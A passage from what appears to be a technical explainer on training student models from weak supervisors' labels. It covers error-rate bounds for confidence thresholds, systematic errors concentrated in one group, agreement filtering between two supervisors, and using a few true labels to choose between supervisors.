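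The formula is valid only if the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the sample. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one of them passes by luck. A simple correction for 20 thresholds divides δ by 20, which raises the margin for 500 labels to 7.7 points and lowers the acceptable observed rate to 2.3%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the uncorrected version as a practical rule in their main example.

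Even a valid upper limit on the error rate applies only to the average across kept labels. Suppose 4% of the kept labels belong to one group and all of them are wrong, while every other kept label is right. A sample of 500 would contain about 20 labels from this group. The observed error rate would be about 4% and the upper limit about 9.5%, so the threshold would pass and the student would train on the group's wrong labels.

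The sample is large enough to reveal the problem to a developer who knows which group to check. If all 20 labels from the group are wrong, the same inequality puts the group's true error rate above 72%. Finding the group is the difficult part, because within-group calibration also works only for groups that someone has specified. A developer should therefore read the 20 mislabeled examples as well as count them, because a shared technical word may be obvious when they are read together.

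### Adding a second supervisor

Even without true labels, a developer can catch some confident mistakes by comparing the supervisor's labels with a second supervisor's. In *agreement filtering*, the developer keeps a label only if both supervisors agree on it. This helps less when the two supervisors make the same mistakes.

In the worked example, the supervisor is right 80% of the time, and its 500 systematic errors all fall among the 800 technical-word items. A second, equally accurate supervisor might follow the same technical-word rule and make its own diffuse errors elsewhere, or it might make all its mistakes independently of the first.

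| Filter | Labels kept | Wrong labels among them | Systematic errors kept | Share wrong in the group of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor's confidence | 5,325 | 9.9% | 450 | 71% |
| Agreement, both follow the technical-word rule | 7,489 | 9.9% | 500 | 62.5% |
| Agreement, independent mistakes | 6,800 | 5.9% | 100 | 29% |

If the two supervisors' mistakes are independent, the second supervisor contradicts 400 of the 500 systematic errors. Right labels become the majority in the group, so a student that gives similar items the most common answer would learn the right rule. If both supervisors follow the technical-word rule, every systematic error passes, as it would with ten supervisors that followed the same rule.

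The agreement rate is of little help in detecting that the supervisors share the rule. They agree on 75% of items when they share it and on 68% when they don't, and a developer could easily take the higher figure as a sign of quality.

With more than two possible answers, independent mistakes are even less likely to match. If two supervisors are each wrong 20% of the time and pick at random among three wrong options when they err, only 2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. This is why agreement worked so well on long multiplication. More options don't help when both supervisors follow the same mistaken rule, because it leads them to the same wrong option.

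In the world-knowledge experiments above, selecting questions on which two weak supervisors agreed had mixed results. Compared with random selection, it raised the scores of the two larger OLMo2 students by 1.6 and 2.0 points but lowered those of the three largest Qwen3 students by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call the two supervisors independent, meaning that they are separate models, but separate models can still make the same mistakes. Shared errors could explain the lower Qwen3 scores, as could a shift in the selected data towards easy questions, on which both supervisors agree.

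### Choosing between supervisors

Li and Cai show why comparing supervisors with each other can't reveal an error they all share. If the truth differed by some amount from what a developer believes, and every supervisor's error differed by the opposite amount, all the labels would be exactly the same. Disagreement between supervisors reveals only how their errors differ.

This can change which supervisor the developer should trust more. The developer cannot use unlabelled data to tell apart the two scenarios described earlier, but the best student comes from giving the two supervisors weights of 5/8 and 3/8 in the first scenario, and those weights reversed in the second.

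True labels can settle the choice. For a linear student and squared error, training on a mixture of supervisors' labels gives the same result as mixing students trained on each supervisor separately. The developer can therefore train one student per supervisor and compare them. For two students with predictions a and b, and a true value f,

error(a) − error(b) = mean(a²) − mean(b²) − 2 × mean(f × (a − b))

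The first two averages require only the students' predictions, and only the last requires true labels. The number of true labels needed therefore depends on the number of supervisors rather than on the size of the student. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce this number further, because some of the missing information then follows from their labels. Li and Cai prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve much on these rates.

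They don't give a fixed number of labels, because closer candidates take more labels to separate. They find that combining weak supervisors with true labels can beat any method that uses the true labels alone. This happens when there are few true labels relative to the task's complexity and the best combination of supervisors captures most of the right answer.

Choosing in this way removes a confident systematic error only if some candidate student has not learned it. The student's training also has to be linear in the labels, which excludes ordinary finetuning of a language model. But a developer can still finetune several students and compare them directly. With two possible labels, only the items on which two students disagree can show which is more accurate. About 200 true labels on such items would usually be enough to identify the better student if it is right in 60% of the disagreements.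 If the students disagree on a tenth of all items, a random sample would need about 2,000 labels to include that many disagreements.
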